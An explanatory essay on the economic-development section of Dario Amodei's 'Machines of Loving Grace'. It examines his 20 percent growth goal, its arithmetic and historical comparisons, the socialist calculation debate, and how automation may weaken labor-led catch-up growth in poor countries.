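# Economic development and global poverty in Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

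## What Amodei wrote about poor countries, and how sure he was

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what advanced AI could do for human life if people managed its dangers. He covers physical health, mental health, economic development, government and the meaning of work. He asks in the section on economic development whether poor countries would share in the gains, and how soon. He calls himself an "informed amateur" in that field, is sure he will get plenty of things wrong, and would like economists and other specialists to write a better version.

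All of the essay's forecasts depend on what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It runs in millions of copies, at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Amodei summarizes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." He thinks it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he does not try to prove that it is coming. He forecasts the 5 to 10 years after it exists.

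Amodei's forecasts cover a stated number of years after powerful AI arrives, but the arrival has no fixed date. In 2024 he reckoned that, on an aggressive timeline, the medical advances could be complete 7 to 12 years later, between 2031 and 2036. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away, and asked readers to imagine it appearing in about 2027. That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he called it likely if the scaling laws (the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power) hold for another year or two. If he is right and powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, the gains he forecast for poor countries should come by some point between 2032 and 2038. Nobody can check the forecasts yet, and checking them later may be difficult because the abilities in his definition of powerful AI need not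 arrive together, and he gives no test for when it has arrived.

Amodei starts from the income gap between poor and rich countries. He puts GDP per capita, a country's yearly output divided by its population, at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. These figures use market exchange rates, the rates at which banks swap currencies. Economists also compare incomes at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower price of things like rent and haircuts in poorer countries. This adjustment narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Growth doesn't close it by itself either. If both places grew by 5 percent in a year, the average American would gain $3,750 and the average person in sub-Saharan Africa $100, and the ratio would stay at about 37 to 1. To converge, the developing world (low- and middle-income countries) needs catch-up growth, which is faster growth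 that comes from adopting methods and machines already used in the frontier economies, the richest and most technically advanced ones. Economists call the spread of those methods diffusion.

Amodei writes that if AI enriches the developed world and does little for the rest, "we should view that as a terrible moral failure". Avoiding that outcome is his minimum, but he has a much more ambitious ideal, in which poor countries catch up even while AI transforms the rich ones.

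### Why an economy is harder than a disease

Amodei is less sure about economies than about medicine, and his reason comes from asking how much extra intelligence would help in each field. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of labor or capital, with everything else unchanged, its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, he argues, other factors will limit what very intelligent AI can do, whether the speed of experiments, missing data, the complexity of the system itself, or what people will accept and the law will allow.

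In biology, he thinks the return to intelligence is high. He estimates that roughly one big discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. More intelligence would have helped them see this sooner. Once a good drug exists, doctors generally use it.

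Much of what holds a poor country back, by contrast, depends on people, including officials, firms, and patients who distrust a treatment that works. Amodei singles out weak institutions and corruption, which deepens poverty and is in turn worsened by it. An AI can draft an excellent procurement law, but a minister who profits from the old one can keep it from being adopted.

Amodei is still hopeful, because health campaigns have eradicated diseases and many countries have gone from poor to rich. He infers that the decisions behind such successes reward intelligence, and that AI could probably make them better than people do now. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the successes show that governments' choices matter but not that other governments failed for lack of intelligence. Where a government already ignores sound advice, better advice would not help. Amodei partly concedes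 this, since he also hopes for targeted measures that get around the human obstacles. He expects intelligence to make such workarounds possible over time, too, but 5 to 10 years is not long for rebuilding a civil service.

### The socialist calculation problem

Amodei's doubts are plainest about whether AI could run an economy outright. He refers to the "socialist calculation problem", a dispute that began with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a state that owns every factory, mine and machine. Citizens can still swap consumer goods, so the planners can learn that people want more cigars. But nobody buys or sells a turbine or a coal seam, so these have no price. Suppose the planners must choose between using a river to make electricity and extending a coal mine. Each project uses a different mix of steel,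 labor and machinery over many years. With market prices, the planners could add up the cost of each mix and see which is lower. Mises argued that without prices they can rarely compare the projects' inputs, even though they can count the output.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error, raising a price if the good ran short and lowering it if stocks piled up. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, then shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. He wrote that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered in fragments that often contradict each other. A shipper knows which steamer is leaving half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Much of this knowledge never enters a statistic, and it quickly goes out of date. Prices let people act on it without anyone collecting it. If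 a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users use less of it without knowing why.

Amodei is "somewhat skeptical" that AI could solve this problem, and thinks governments should not hand over their economic policy even if it could. In a footnote, he gives a reason for his skepticism that differs somewhat from Mises's and Hayek's. He suspects that an economy resembles a chaotic system, in which small measurement errors grow so fast that a huge increase in computing power makes forecasts only slightly longer. He also reports an objection from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who reviewed a draft of the essay. Brynjolfsson argues that large companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to hold enough central knowledge to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could, which may force economists to revise Hayek's view of who has the best knowledge.

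Brynjolfsson has since worked the objection out in full with Hitzig. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. In the model, λ is the factor by which directing both cafés jointly multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of its value that a manager's effort keeps without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α. With α at 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60 percent. But this holds only if the managers' knowledge of their neighborhoods can be passed to headquarters. If it can't, the managers should own the cafés, which is Hayek's answer. Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. In a larger chain, if it can keep track of only half the branches, the λ that guarantees higher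 output is twice as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI loosens both limits, since it turns know-how into data and can process far more data at once. They point to Walmart, which began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987 and had central staff decide what each store stocked.

That evidence is about firms, though, and firms can rely on market prices that a planner lacks. Walmart, for example, buys its trucks at prices set by other people's bargaining. Mises had already noticed that the state-run enterprises of his day could keep sensible accounts because they were surrounded by a market. Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the chapter, also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies. He suggests that AI might just as well decentralize by giving small shopkeepers the skills of a head office.

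A deeper objection is that some of the knowledge does not exist until somebody takes a risk. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's own surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but the company's co-founder launched it anyway, and no planner could have looked up the demand beforehand. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) likewise reads Hayek as arguing that markets produce new signals as well as passing on old ones. A sufficiently capable AI might make such bets itself, but it would then be acting as an entrepreneur and would still need a market to find out whether it was right.

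All this rules out less of what Amodei promises than one might expect, because he does not need a planner. He has in mind "more modest interventions", with AI improving a few large decisions and leaving the rest to markets. Brynjolfsson's argument would apply least in the poorest countries anyway. Walmart learns about its customers from its sales records, but where people trade mostly in cash and off the books, a finance ministry has no such records to centralize.

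### How sure he was, promise by promise

At the end of the section on development, Amodei ranks his predictions by confidence. He is optimistic that AI's medical advances will reach poor countries quickly. On economic growth he is "hopeful, though not confident", and he calls 20 percent a year a "dream scenario" that he does not expect by default. He worries that some people will refuse AI's benefits and fall further behind, but suspects that refusal will fade. He hopes the developing world will at least surpass where rich countries are today, but says it won't fully catch up with them in the first few years. Both could happen because rich countries would be advancing too.

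Amodei sounds surer about reducing poverty in the essay's fourth section, on peace and government, than he did earlier. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy in the way he thinks it will "structurally advance human health and alleviate poverty". Later he says he is "not nearly as confident" in his ideas for better courts and public services as he is in the advances in biology, neuroscience and poverty alleviation.

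Some of the conflict goes away on a closer reading. Amodei can be only modestly confident about growth and still be more confident about it than about reforming the courts. Poverty can also fall without poor countries catching up. A malaria vaccine and cheap electricity could change a family's life in Malawi while the income ratio with the United States stayed the same. The word "structurally" is harder to reconcile with his earlier caution. He uses it to set poverty apart from democracy, for which he says people will have to fight. Yet a few pages earlier he had warned that success against poverty "is not guaranteed and depends on our collective efforts", which means people will have to fight for that too. The hesitant version deserves more weight because he gives reasons for it, while the later remarks are asides in an argument about something else.

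### Access within countries, and access with conditions

Most of what Amodei writes about inequality concerns the gap between countries, which he considers the most important form. Within countries, he distinguishes access to new technologies from wealth. He is more optimistic about access, especially in the developed world, for two reasons. Markets work better there and tend to bring prices down. Mobile phones, for example, were once a luxury for the rich, but most people now carry phones of similar quality. Governments there are also more responsive to their citizens, who he expects will demand life-extending treatments, and have the administrative capacity to run universal programs. He writes that inequality of wealth "seems harder." By January 2026, he was listing a radical concentration of wealth among the dangers of AI.

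The two reasons may not hold in poor countries. Where markets work badly and the state cannot deliver, a new treatment may reach only the better-off districts of the capital. Amodei says very little about this case, and the measure he uses, GDP per capita, would not reveal it, because an average can rise while most people's incomes stand still.

His foreign policy raises a different problem of access. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in powerful AI, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use military superiority as pressure, while offering AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hopes that even the coalition's worst adversaries would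 eventually find it better to stop competing and "receive all the benefits".

This is hard to reconcile with promises of dignity and equality that, in Amodei's words, "we owe to every human being on earth". The incentive works only if those outside the bargain go without its benefits, and they would include poor people whose governments turn it down, many of whom will have had no say. The coalition could soften the conflict by withholding advanced chips but sending vaccines to everyone, but Amodei does not make that distinction. He might answer that the bargain will eventually include everyone, but a delay of a few years would take up much of the 5 to 10 years his promise covers. The best reason to keep medicine and schooling out of the bargain is his own expectation that better mental health, well-being and education will turn people toward democracy. Withholding them from people who live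 under autocrats would therefore slow the change the coalition wants.

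## The goal of 20 percent growth a year

Amodei suggests that the developing world could aim for GDP growth of 20 percent a year, half from "AI-enabled economic decisions" and half from the natural spread of technologies that AI helped invent or improve. If that happened, he writes, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's current GDP per capita in 5 to 10 years, and much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current US level.

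### Where each half comes from

The 10 percent annual growth meant to come from better decisions matches what several East Asian economies achieved in the last decades of the twentieth century. Amodei notes that they grew by about 10 percent a year after inflation. Their planners pulled "a few key levers", such as pushing industry to export and refusing to rely on natural resources, rather than running whole economies. He thinks it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or exceed that growth rate.

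East Asian growth was a little slower than Amodei remembers. China averaged close to 10 percent a year for three decades after 1978, but South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore were nearer 8 or 9 percent. Economists still argue about how much of this growth the planners caused. These countries also saved a lot and sent nearly all their children to school, and other governments tried industrial policy with little success. Reaching 10 percent growth through exports would also be harder if the whole developing world tried it at once, because each country would have more trouble finding buyers.

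Amodei has no historical rate to support the other 10 percent. He expects healthier people to be more productive. He also thinks that energy technology, transport drones, building materials and better logistics may spread through markets without help from charities, as cell phones did in sub-Saharan Africa.

Phones are good evidence that a useful product can reach poor people quickly, but weak evidence for 10 percent growth. A review by the research organization Rethink Priorities, *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), discusses M-Pesa, an East African service for sending money by phone. M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped families keep up their spending in bad times. The evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is much weaker, because most people used it for payments and few to build up capital. Schram (2024), in *The AI Development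 Fallacy*, a blog post replying to Amodei, goes further and says that mobile internet did almost nothing for productivity, growth or living standards. He cites no studies, and the M-Pesa findings contradict him on living standards, though they support him on growth.

### Counting technology twice

The 20 percent goal adds 10 percent growth from decisions to 10 percent from technology, but in East Asia the two overlapped. Korean and Taiwanese firms grew by buying foreign machines, licensing foreign designs and learning what foreign customers wanted. Export policies worked largely because they pushed firms to do this. The 10 percent that Amodei credits to decisions therefore already includes a lot of growth from imported technology, and adding another 10 percent for technology counts some of that growth twice.

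Amodei could reply that East Asia could import only the technology that existed at the time. If powerful AI invents many new technologies, poor countries will have more to import and could grow faster than South Korea did. That is a fair argument for a goal above 10 percent, but not for 20 percent in particular. The same engineers, ports and power lines would have to handle both the old technology and the new.

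Investment also limits growth. To grow at a steady rate, a country has to expand its stock of factories, roads and houses at about that rate, and also replace what wears out. Suppose the stock is worth two years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year. At 10 percent growth, the country must invest 2 × (10 + 5) = 30 percent of its output. At 20 percent growth, it must invest 50 percent. China at its peak invested a little under half of its output, and sub-Saharan Africa invests about a fifth. Foreign money could cover part of the difference. AI could also reduce the investment needed by getting more output from each machine, but the improvement would have to be huge.

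### The arithmetic

At 20 percent growth a year, income reaches 2.49 times its starting level in 5 years and 6.19 times in 10. Amodei's figure of $2,000 per person for sub-Saharan Africa would become about $4,980 and then $12,380. China's GDP per capita was about $13,000 when he wrote, so the region would nearly reach it at the end of his range of 5 to 10 years. Reaching it in 5 years would require growth of 45 percent a year.

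Population growth pushes the date back. Amodei's 20 percent refers to total output, but his target is for output per person. Because the region's population grows by about 2.5 percent a year, output per person would grow by only about 17.1 percent. His starting point is also too high. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita* (2025), a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes, puts the region at $1,533 in 2024, down from $1,865 in 2022.

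| Starting income and growth per person | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years to reach $13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000, growing 20% | $4,980 | $12,380 | 10.3 |
| $2,000, growing 17.1% | $4,400 | $9,670 | 11.9 |
| $1,533, growing 20% | $3,810 | $9,490 | 11.7 |
| $1,533, growing 17.1% | $3,370 | $7,410 | 13.6 |

The drop since 2022 came partly from currencies such as the Nigerian naira losing value against the dollar. Adjusted for inflation, output per person in the region's developing countries rose between 2020 and 2024, but by only 0.8 percent a year, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Developing Countries in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025).

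Currencies can also strengthen against the dollar. China's GDP per capita rose sixfold between 2006 and 2021, from about $2,100 to about $12,600, while its real output per person only tripled. Dollar inflation and a stronger yuan account for the difference. Fast growth tends to raise a poor country's prices and currency, so if Africa really grew by 20 percent a year, it would probably reach $13,000 sooner than the table shows.

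The claim about passing the United States is harder to support. A country growing 20 percent a year must start near $12,100 a person to reach $75,000 in 10 years. China and Mexico do, but few other developing countries can, because the World Bank classes countries above roughly $14,000 a person as high-income. Indonesia and Vietnam start just under $5,000. India starts at about $2,700 and would end at about $16,700.

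This claim is mostly wrong at market exchange rates but roughly right at purchasing power parity. Adjusting for purchasing power doesn't change the American figure, because economists use American prices as the baseline, but it raises the figures for Indonesia and Vietnam to about $16,000 a person and India's to about $11,000. At 20 percent growth a year, Indonesia and Vietnam would pass $75,000 in eight or nine years, and India would fall just short, at about $68,000 after ten.

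These calculations leave out growth in the United States. If American incomes grew by 10 percent a year and African incomes by 20 percent, after 10 years they would average about $194,500 and $12,380. The ratio between them would fall from about 37 to about 16, but the absolute gap would widen from $73,000 to about $182,000. Africa would need about 42 years to catch up at those rates.

### How it compares with the fastest growth on record

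Current growth forecasts for sub-Saharan Africa are a tenth of the goal or less. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) forecasts that output per person there will grow by 1.6 percent in 2026 and about 2 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. At 2 percent a year, output per person would take more than a century to rise from $1,533 to $13,000.

The fastest-growing economies in modern history have also fallen well short of 20 percent a year. In 2008 the Commission on Growth and Development, a panel of economists and policymakers, counted only 13 economies that had averaged annual growth of 7 percent or more for at least 25 years since 1950. China's best single year since its reforms began in 1978 was about 15 percent.

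The exceptions are small countries that found oil. The economy of Guyana, which has about 800,000 people, grew by an average of about 40 percent a year from 2020 to 2024, after ExxonMobil and its partners began pumping oil offshore. Equatorial Guinea had a similar boom from the mid-1990s, but most of its people stayed poor. In both countries, oil exports raised GDP much faster than ordinary households' incomes.

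Those booms are a bad model for Amodei's goal, because he counts resisting resource wealth among East Asia's wise decisions. AI may also make that wealth harder to resist. Rethink Priorities warns that building AI raises demand for minerals found largely in countries with weak governments, where the income can keep a corrupt elite in power. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies most of the world's cobalt and is still one of the poorest countries on earth.

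### How Amodei used the number in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei says his earlier essay suggested that sustained growth of 10–20 percent a year "may be possible". The passage is about the economy in general, with no mention of poor countries or a dream scenario, and it leads into a warning about jobs. He also describes a possible "geographic inequality", close to the opposite of catching up, in which Silicon Valley becomes an economy of its own, moving at a different speed and leaving the rest of the world behind.

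A month later, at the AI Impact Summit in India, he again distinguished between rich and poor countries. He thought AI might bring the developed world 10 percent growth, and called India one of the few places where he wondered about "20 or 25 per cent", though he admitted that this "sounds absurd" (Outlook Business, *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India*, 2026). His reasons were that India has a lot of catching up to do, a lot of technical talent and an eagerness to adopt AI. As evidence of this eagerness, he pointed out that Indian use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had doubled in four months, and that technical tasks made up more of it than in most countries (Business Today, 2026). This is evidence about India's programmers, and he conceded that Claude still had some way to go with the less common regional languages that many farmers speak.

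The remark about India sets a higher figure than the 2024 goal, 25 percent rather than 20, but applies it much more narrowly. If India is one of only a few places where such growth is conceivable, the goal no longer covers most of the developing world. His reasons also support this narrower scope, because a country with few engineers and little electricity cannot do what he hopes India will do.

His figures for rich countries also vary. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a short item on advanced economies, reports his figure as 10 to 15 percent.

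Anthropic has since published a model of the American economy. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, said at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank that AI could raise American output to $44 trillion by 2030, from just over $30 trillion now, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). He acknowledged that the number "sounds very outlandish".

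Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes three scenarios. In the most extreme, growth reaches 15 percent a year, which the company thinks would probably require AI that improves itself. Unemployment in that scenario reaches nearly 12 percent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The other two scenarios put output at $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion. Some of the economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI speeds up technology. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that the model adds up what the economy could produce but does not account for whether people who had lost their jobs could buy it.

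The model leaves out poor countries, but its extreme case would make catching up much harder for them. If the United States kept growing by 15 percent a year and sub-Saharan Africa by 20 percent, sub-Saharan Africa would need about 85 years to catch up. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press reported in *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) that officials at the meetings worried about some countries falling behind. Clark suggested that more countries could join in by helping to build data centers, but that is little use to a country without reliable electricity.

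### Whether good advice is what poor countries lack

Half of the 20 percent growth depends on better decisions, so it matters whether poor countries lack good advice or governments that would follow it. Few development economists have addressed Amodei by name on this question. North (2025), a commentator who answered the essay passage by passage, responded to its optimism about markets by complaining about how fast modern technology creates plutocrats.

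Hanney's *There is no randomising a technological revolution* offers a reason for the economists' silence, though it does not discuss Amodei's essay. Development economists have spent decades perfecting randomized trials, which test one program at a time and cannot test a change to a whole economy. Academic careers also reward caution. Hanney thinks development economists have left the argument to computer scientists on the American West Coast who know little economics.

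Schram addresses the growth goal directly in his post, arguing that corruption and weak government are the problems technology is worst at solving, and that grand plans designed by experts have failed for decades. He adds that AI could help dictators watch and manipulate their citizens. His examples are uneven, since he counts the Green Revolution among the failures even though its new crops and fertilizers greatly increased harvests. He also unfairly says that Amodei's essay "blithely asserts" 20 percent growth, which Amodei offers only as a dream scenario and with warnings about corruption.

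Rethink Priorities makes a more careful version of the case, though not in response to Amodei. It draws on a study that credits the success of South Korea and Taiwan to officials who were, unusually, both independent enough to resist corruption and close enough to business to know what firms needed. AI might help with the independence, for example by checking government contracts for fraud. But the trust between officials and firms took decades to build, and AI has no obvious way to speed that up. Software that finds unpaid taxes also won't make a government collect them from its allies, and a government can buy such software just for show.

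The effect of AI on a ruler's incentives may matter more. In the East Asian bargain the review describes, citizens put up with their governments in return for rising incomes, so rulers had to deliver growth to stay in power. Cheap surveillance and propaganda give rulers another way to stay in power. A government might therefore lose its reason to want growth just as AI becomes able to design an excellent plan for it.

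Bad rulers do not explain every case either. *We don't know why Malawi is poor* examines a peaceful democracy with no resource curse, where subsistence farming still dominates the economy. It argues that something other than technology holds Malawi back and has already cancelled out earlier productivity gains, that it may do the same to the gains from AI, and that forecasters who expect otherwise need to explain what will be different. But if nobody knows what the obstacle is, identifying it would be a good task for a very capable researcher, which makes Amodei's faith in intelligence look more reasonable here.

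Amodei could also point out that weak institutions need not be permanent, since South Korea was poor and corrupt in 1960 and its government became more capable as the country grew. Still, advice from AI finance ministers would help most in countries whose governments already work fairly well, so it might at first widen the gaps among poor countries.

### Who would appoint an AI finance minister

Amodei recognizes that governments would have to choose this help. He asks how they could adopt AI economic policymakers "while respecting the principle of self-determination" and says some would be keen and others skeptical, but he does not answer the question.

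Amodei does not want an AI to run economic policy, so "finance minister" is an odd title for what he has in mind. If the AI only advises, a minister who ignores economists today can ignore it too, and much of the extra growth never comes. Lenders could insist that a government follow the advice, but that would repeat the structural adjustment loans of the 1980s and 1990s. The IMF and the World Bank made those loans on the condition that governments change their policies, and many borrowers felt they had lost control of their own affairs.

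A central banker is an easier case, because many parliaments already let an independent body set interest rates, give it a narrow goal such as low inflation, and keep the power to change the law. They could let that body rely heavily on AI without giving up much control. A budget is different because it settles who pays and who benefits, and voters have a claim to decide that even if they decide badly. But better central banking alone is unlikely to achieve the 20 percent goal. Steady prices alone have never produced even 10 percent growth, and the finance minister and the rest of the cabinet control most of the policies that Amodei admires.

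Hanney points out that a poor country's government has almost nobody disinterested to ask about AI. The World Bank may be its lender, AI companies want revenue, and consultants want to sell it expensive systems. Perhaps the right advice is to skip the data centers, fix the electricity supply and wait a few years for cheaper models, but none of these advisers gains by saying so. An AI finance minister built by Anthropic or one of its rivals would have the same conflict of interest. A government could reduce this conflict by running an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, on its own computers. It would still need its own economists to recognize when the model was wrong.

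## Catching up when AI can do the work

The East Asian governments that Amodei wants AI advisers to match could rely on workers who would accept low wages. If machines can do that work for less, the same policies may not bring the same growth. Amodei gives this problem two sentences, writing that automation makes development harder, particularly for countries that have not yet industrialized, and that economists and policymakers need to find a way for those countries to grow.

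### How cheap labor made countries richer

A garment worker in a poor country might earn $3 a day, while an American earns $150. *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, uses these figures to explain how countries have escaped poverty. The savings on wages more than cover the cost of shipping and the occasional bad batch, so a clothing company builds its factory in the poor country. It brings sewing machines, managers who know how to run a production line, and foreign buyers who reject crooked seams. The exports earn dollars, which pay for more foreign machines. Workers learn the methods and later use them at other firms or in businesses of their own.

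The country's output also grows when people move from farms to factories, even if nobody gets better at either job. Suppose a farm worker produces $1,000 worth of goods a year and a factory worker $4,000, and 80 of every 100 workers farm while the rest work in factories. If two farm workers move to a factory, the output of all 100 rises from $160,000 to $166,000, or nearly 4 percent.

Simple factories cost little to set up, so the profits from one industry can pay for the next. South Korea moved from textiles in the 1960s to heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. AI Frontiers puts the country's GDP per capita at $67 in 1953 and $33,000 in 2020, a nearly 500-fold increase. American prices rose about tenfold over the same years, so the real increase was closer to 50-fold.

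Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, points out that this kind of growth also left governments with less need to redistribute income, because workers in industries like textiles earned most of the new income. Tadepalli was a development economist before moving into AI safety, and says cheerfully that these opinions are worth very little.

### What happens when nobody needs the workers

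Low wages attract an employer only if the employer still wants workers. Suppose a call-center worker costs $4 an hour in Nairobi and $20 in Ohio. If AI doubles what each of them can do, the Kenyan worker still costs a fifth as much. If AI does the whole job for $1 an hour, the employer has no reason to hire either.

VoxDev, a website on development economics, reports an argument of the first kind, that India's workers will still be cheaper when everybody has AI. But India has already moved beyond the simplest exports, such as logo design and basic coding, and AI is likely to take over that work quickly. Countries that hoped to start with those exports may find no such work left. Kenya, for example, has been planning for a million jobs in call centers and back-office work over five years.

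Tadepalli thinks this kind of export industry is dead, but also that people overrated it, because its success in India and the Philippines never showed that other countries could do the same. The economist Dani Rodrik favors services that people buy at home, such as transport and shops. These would be harder for AI to replace because they involve physical work. Tadepalli objects that trucks need goods to carry and shops need goods to sell, so these services cannot grow far without manufacturing.

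Even before AI, manufacturing was becoming a harder way for poor countries to catch up, as factories needed more machinery and fewer people. An AI Frontiers article argues that automation will speed this up, so factories will tend to stay where the expensive machines already are, and those that do open in poor countries will train fewer workers. The article cites a forecast that Bangladesh could lose as much as 60 percent of its garment jobs in 15 years, but concedes that it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing.

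### What Amodei told Patel

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that countries catch up because they have underused labor, to which richer countries can bring capital and know-how. Patel said this stops working if the world is no longer short of labor, and asked whether the hope was then to rely on philanthropy.

Amodei replied that philanthropy should play some role, but that growth is "better and stronger if we can make it endogenous", meaning driven by a country's own industries. He would like to see data centers in Africa, as long as China does not own them. He also expects AI to lead to many new biotech companies, and wants some of them to start in the developing world. He said that people will still have to found these companies and supervise the AI models during the transition, and that some of those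 people should be in poor countries.

None of this would employ many people. A large data center may need only a couple of hundred permanent staff once it is built, and a drug company that uses AI to do most of its research would not hire many people either. Sub-Saharan Africa needs roughly 15 million more jobs each year to keep up with its growing workforce. Creating that many jobs through data centers, at 200 jobs each, would take 75,000 new ones a year, several times the number that exist worldwide. Garment factories, by contrast, employ about 4 million people in Bangladesh alone.

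Besides creating jobs, a data center can sell computing abroad for dollars, pay taxes and give the local power company a reliable customer. But like Guyana's oil, it could raise GDP much faster than ordinary people's incomes.

Supervising AI could employ more people, but it requires skills that poor countries are short of. Björkegren's *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 percent of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, such as management or engineering, against 41 percent in rich countries. Björkegren expects that even automated systems will need experts to oversee them. Brazil and India may have enough experts, but most poorer countries probably do not. On Amodei's question about the return to intelligence, Björkegren doubts that millions of data scientists could do much for small farms, because other things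 hold the farms back.

It also matters who would own these industries. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a small number of companies in a few economies control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centers. Amodei ruled out Chinese owners in Africa but did not call for African ones. If an American company owns the data center, the host country gets some wages and taxes, but the profits go abroad.

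In the same interview, Amodei suggested that autocracies might be allowed to buy AI-developed cures but not chips or data centers. This separates medicine from computing, which his 2024 essay did not do, but it would also keep those countries out of the industry he recommends for growth.

Amodei told Patel that growth will come easily with powerful AI but that sharing the benefits will be hard. In January 2026 he had described a "nightmare" in which about 10 million people, or one in every 800 on earth, pull away economically from everyone else. Putting data centers in Africa would do little to prevent this if those same people owned them.

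### How better technology can make a country poorer

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz think some countries could end up poorer than they are now, as well as further behind. Their 2021 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, starts with the factor price frontier, a curve that shows the highest wage an economy can pay at each level of return on capital. Better technology moves the curve outward, so workers and owners of capital could both earn more. But the market may instead give owners more than the whole gain, so that wages fall. To tell which happens, Korinek and Stiglitz ask whether firms want more or fewer workers at the old wage.

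Their simplest model concerns a country that exports natural resources. Rich countries combine those resources, N, with their own skilled labor, L, to produce the world's output:

Y = L^γ × N^(1−γ)

In this formula γ (gamma) is the share of output that goes to skilled labor, and the exporter receives the rest. Suppose an invention lets manufacturers use fewer resources and more skilled labor, so that the exporter's share drops from 30 percent to 20 percent. If the invention also raises world output by 7 percent, the exporter's income falls by 29 percent while everybody else's rises by 22 percent. World output would have to grow by 50 percent for the exporter to break even.

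Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to reduce the need for both natural resources and labor, which are what most developing countries sell. The claim about resources looks doubtful for now, because building AI has increased demand for minerals. The claim about labor has more support. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) modeled robots that replace only unskilled workers. They found that GDP could fall permanently in a country with many such workers, because the goods it sells become cheaper relative to the goods it buys.

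Korinek and Stiglitz show that, in theory, a clear improvement in technology eventually makes workers better off if the long-run interest rate stays the same. Investors add capital until its return falls back to the old level, and the rest of the gain goes to wages. But an AI boom might keep interest rates high for years. And when machines can do nearly everything, wages could rise or fall, according to Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, because workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger output.

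A government can tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers, but no authority can do this across borders. With AI, most of the winners may be in a few places. A software company pays to develop its product once and can then sell it everywhere, so one firm may serve the whole world and pay most of its taxes at home. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore want international rules that let countries tax digital business done within their borders. They think China, which has moved beyond cheap labor, could be among the winners.

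### What a ten-year delay would cost

A country can also fall far behind just by being late, as Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) argues. Its author, Rafael Latham-Proença, makes grants for the foundation and also writes as Rafael Proenca.

Proenca treats an economy as a list of tasks. Firms give a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a person. As machines get cheaper, they take over more tasks, and growth speeds up because output depends less on scarce workers. Once machines do everything, they can also build more machines, and in Proenca's main scenario the economy grows by 18 percent a year. He takes that rate from a model by Korinek and Suh, in which every $2 of machinery produces $1 of output a year, people invest 56 percent of output, and 10 percent of the machinery wears out each year. This gives 0.56 × 0.5 −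 0.10 = 0.18.

Poor countries would automate later because their workers are cheaper and their machines cost more to finance and run. Proenca imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. It would save $15,000 a year in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but lose $48,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halves every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to the Malawian wage. The real delay should be shorter, because lower-paid workers usually get less done in a day. Proenca estimates a ten-year delay, based mainly on history. Computers and mobile phones reached poor countries six to eight years after rich ones, and heavy use took longer.

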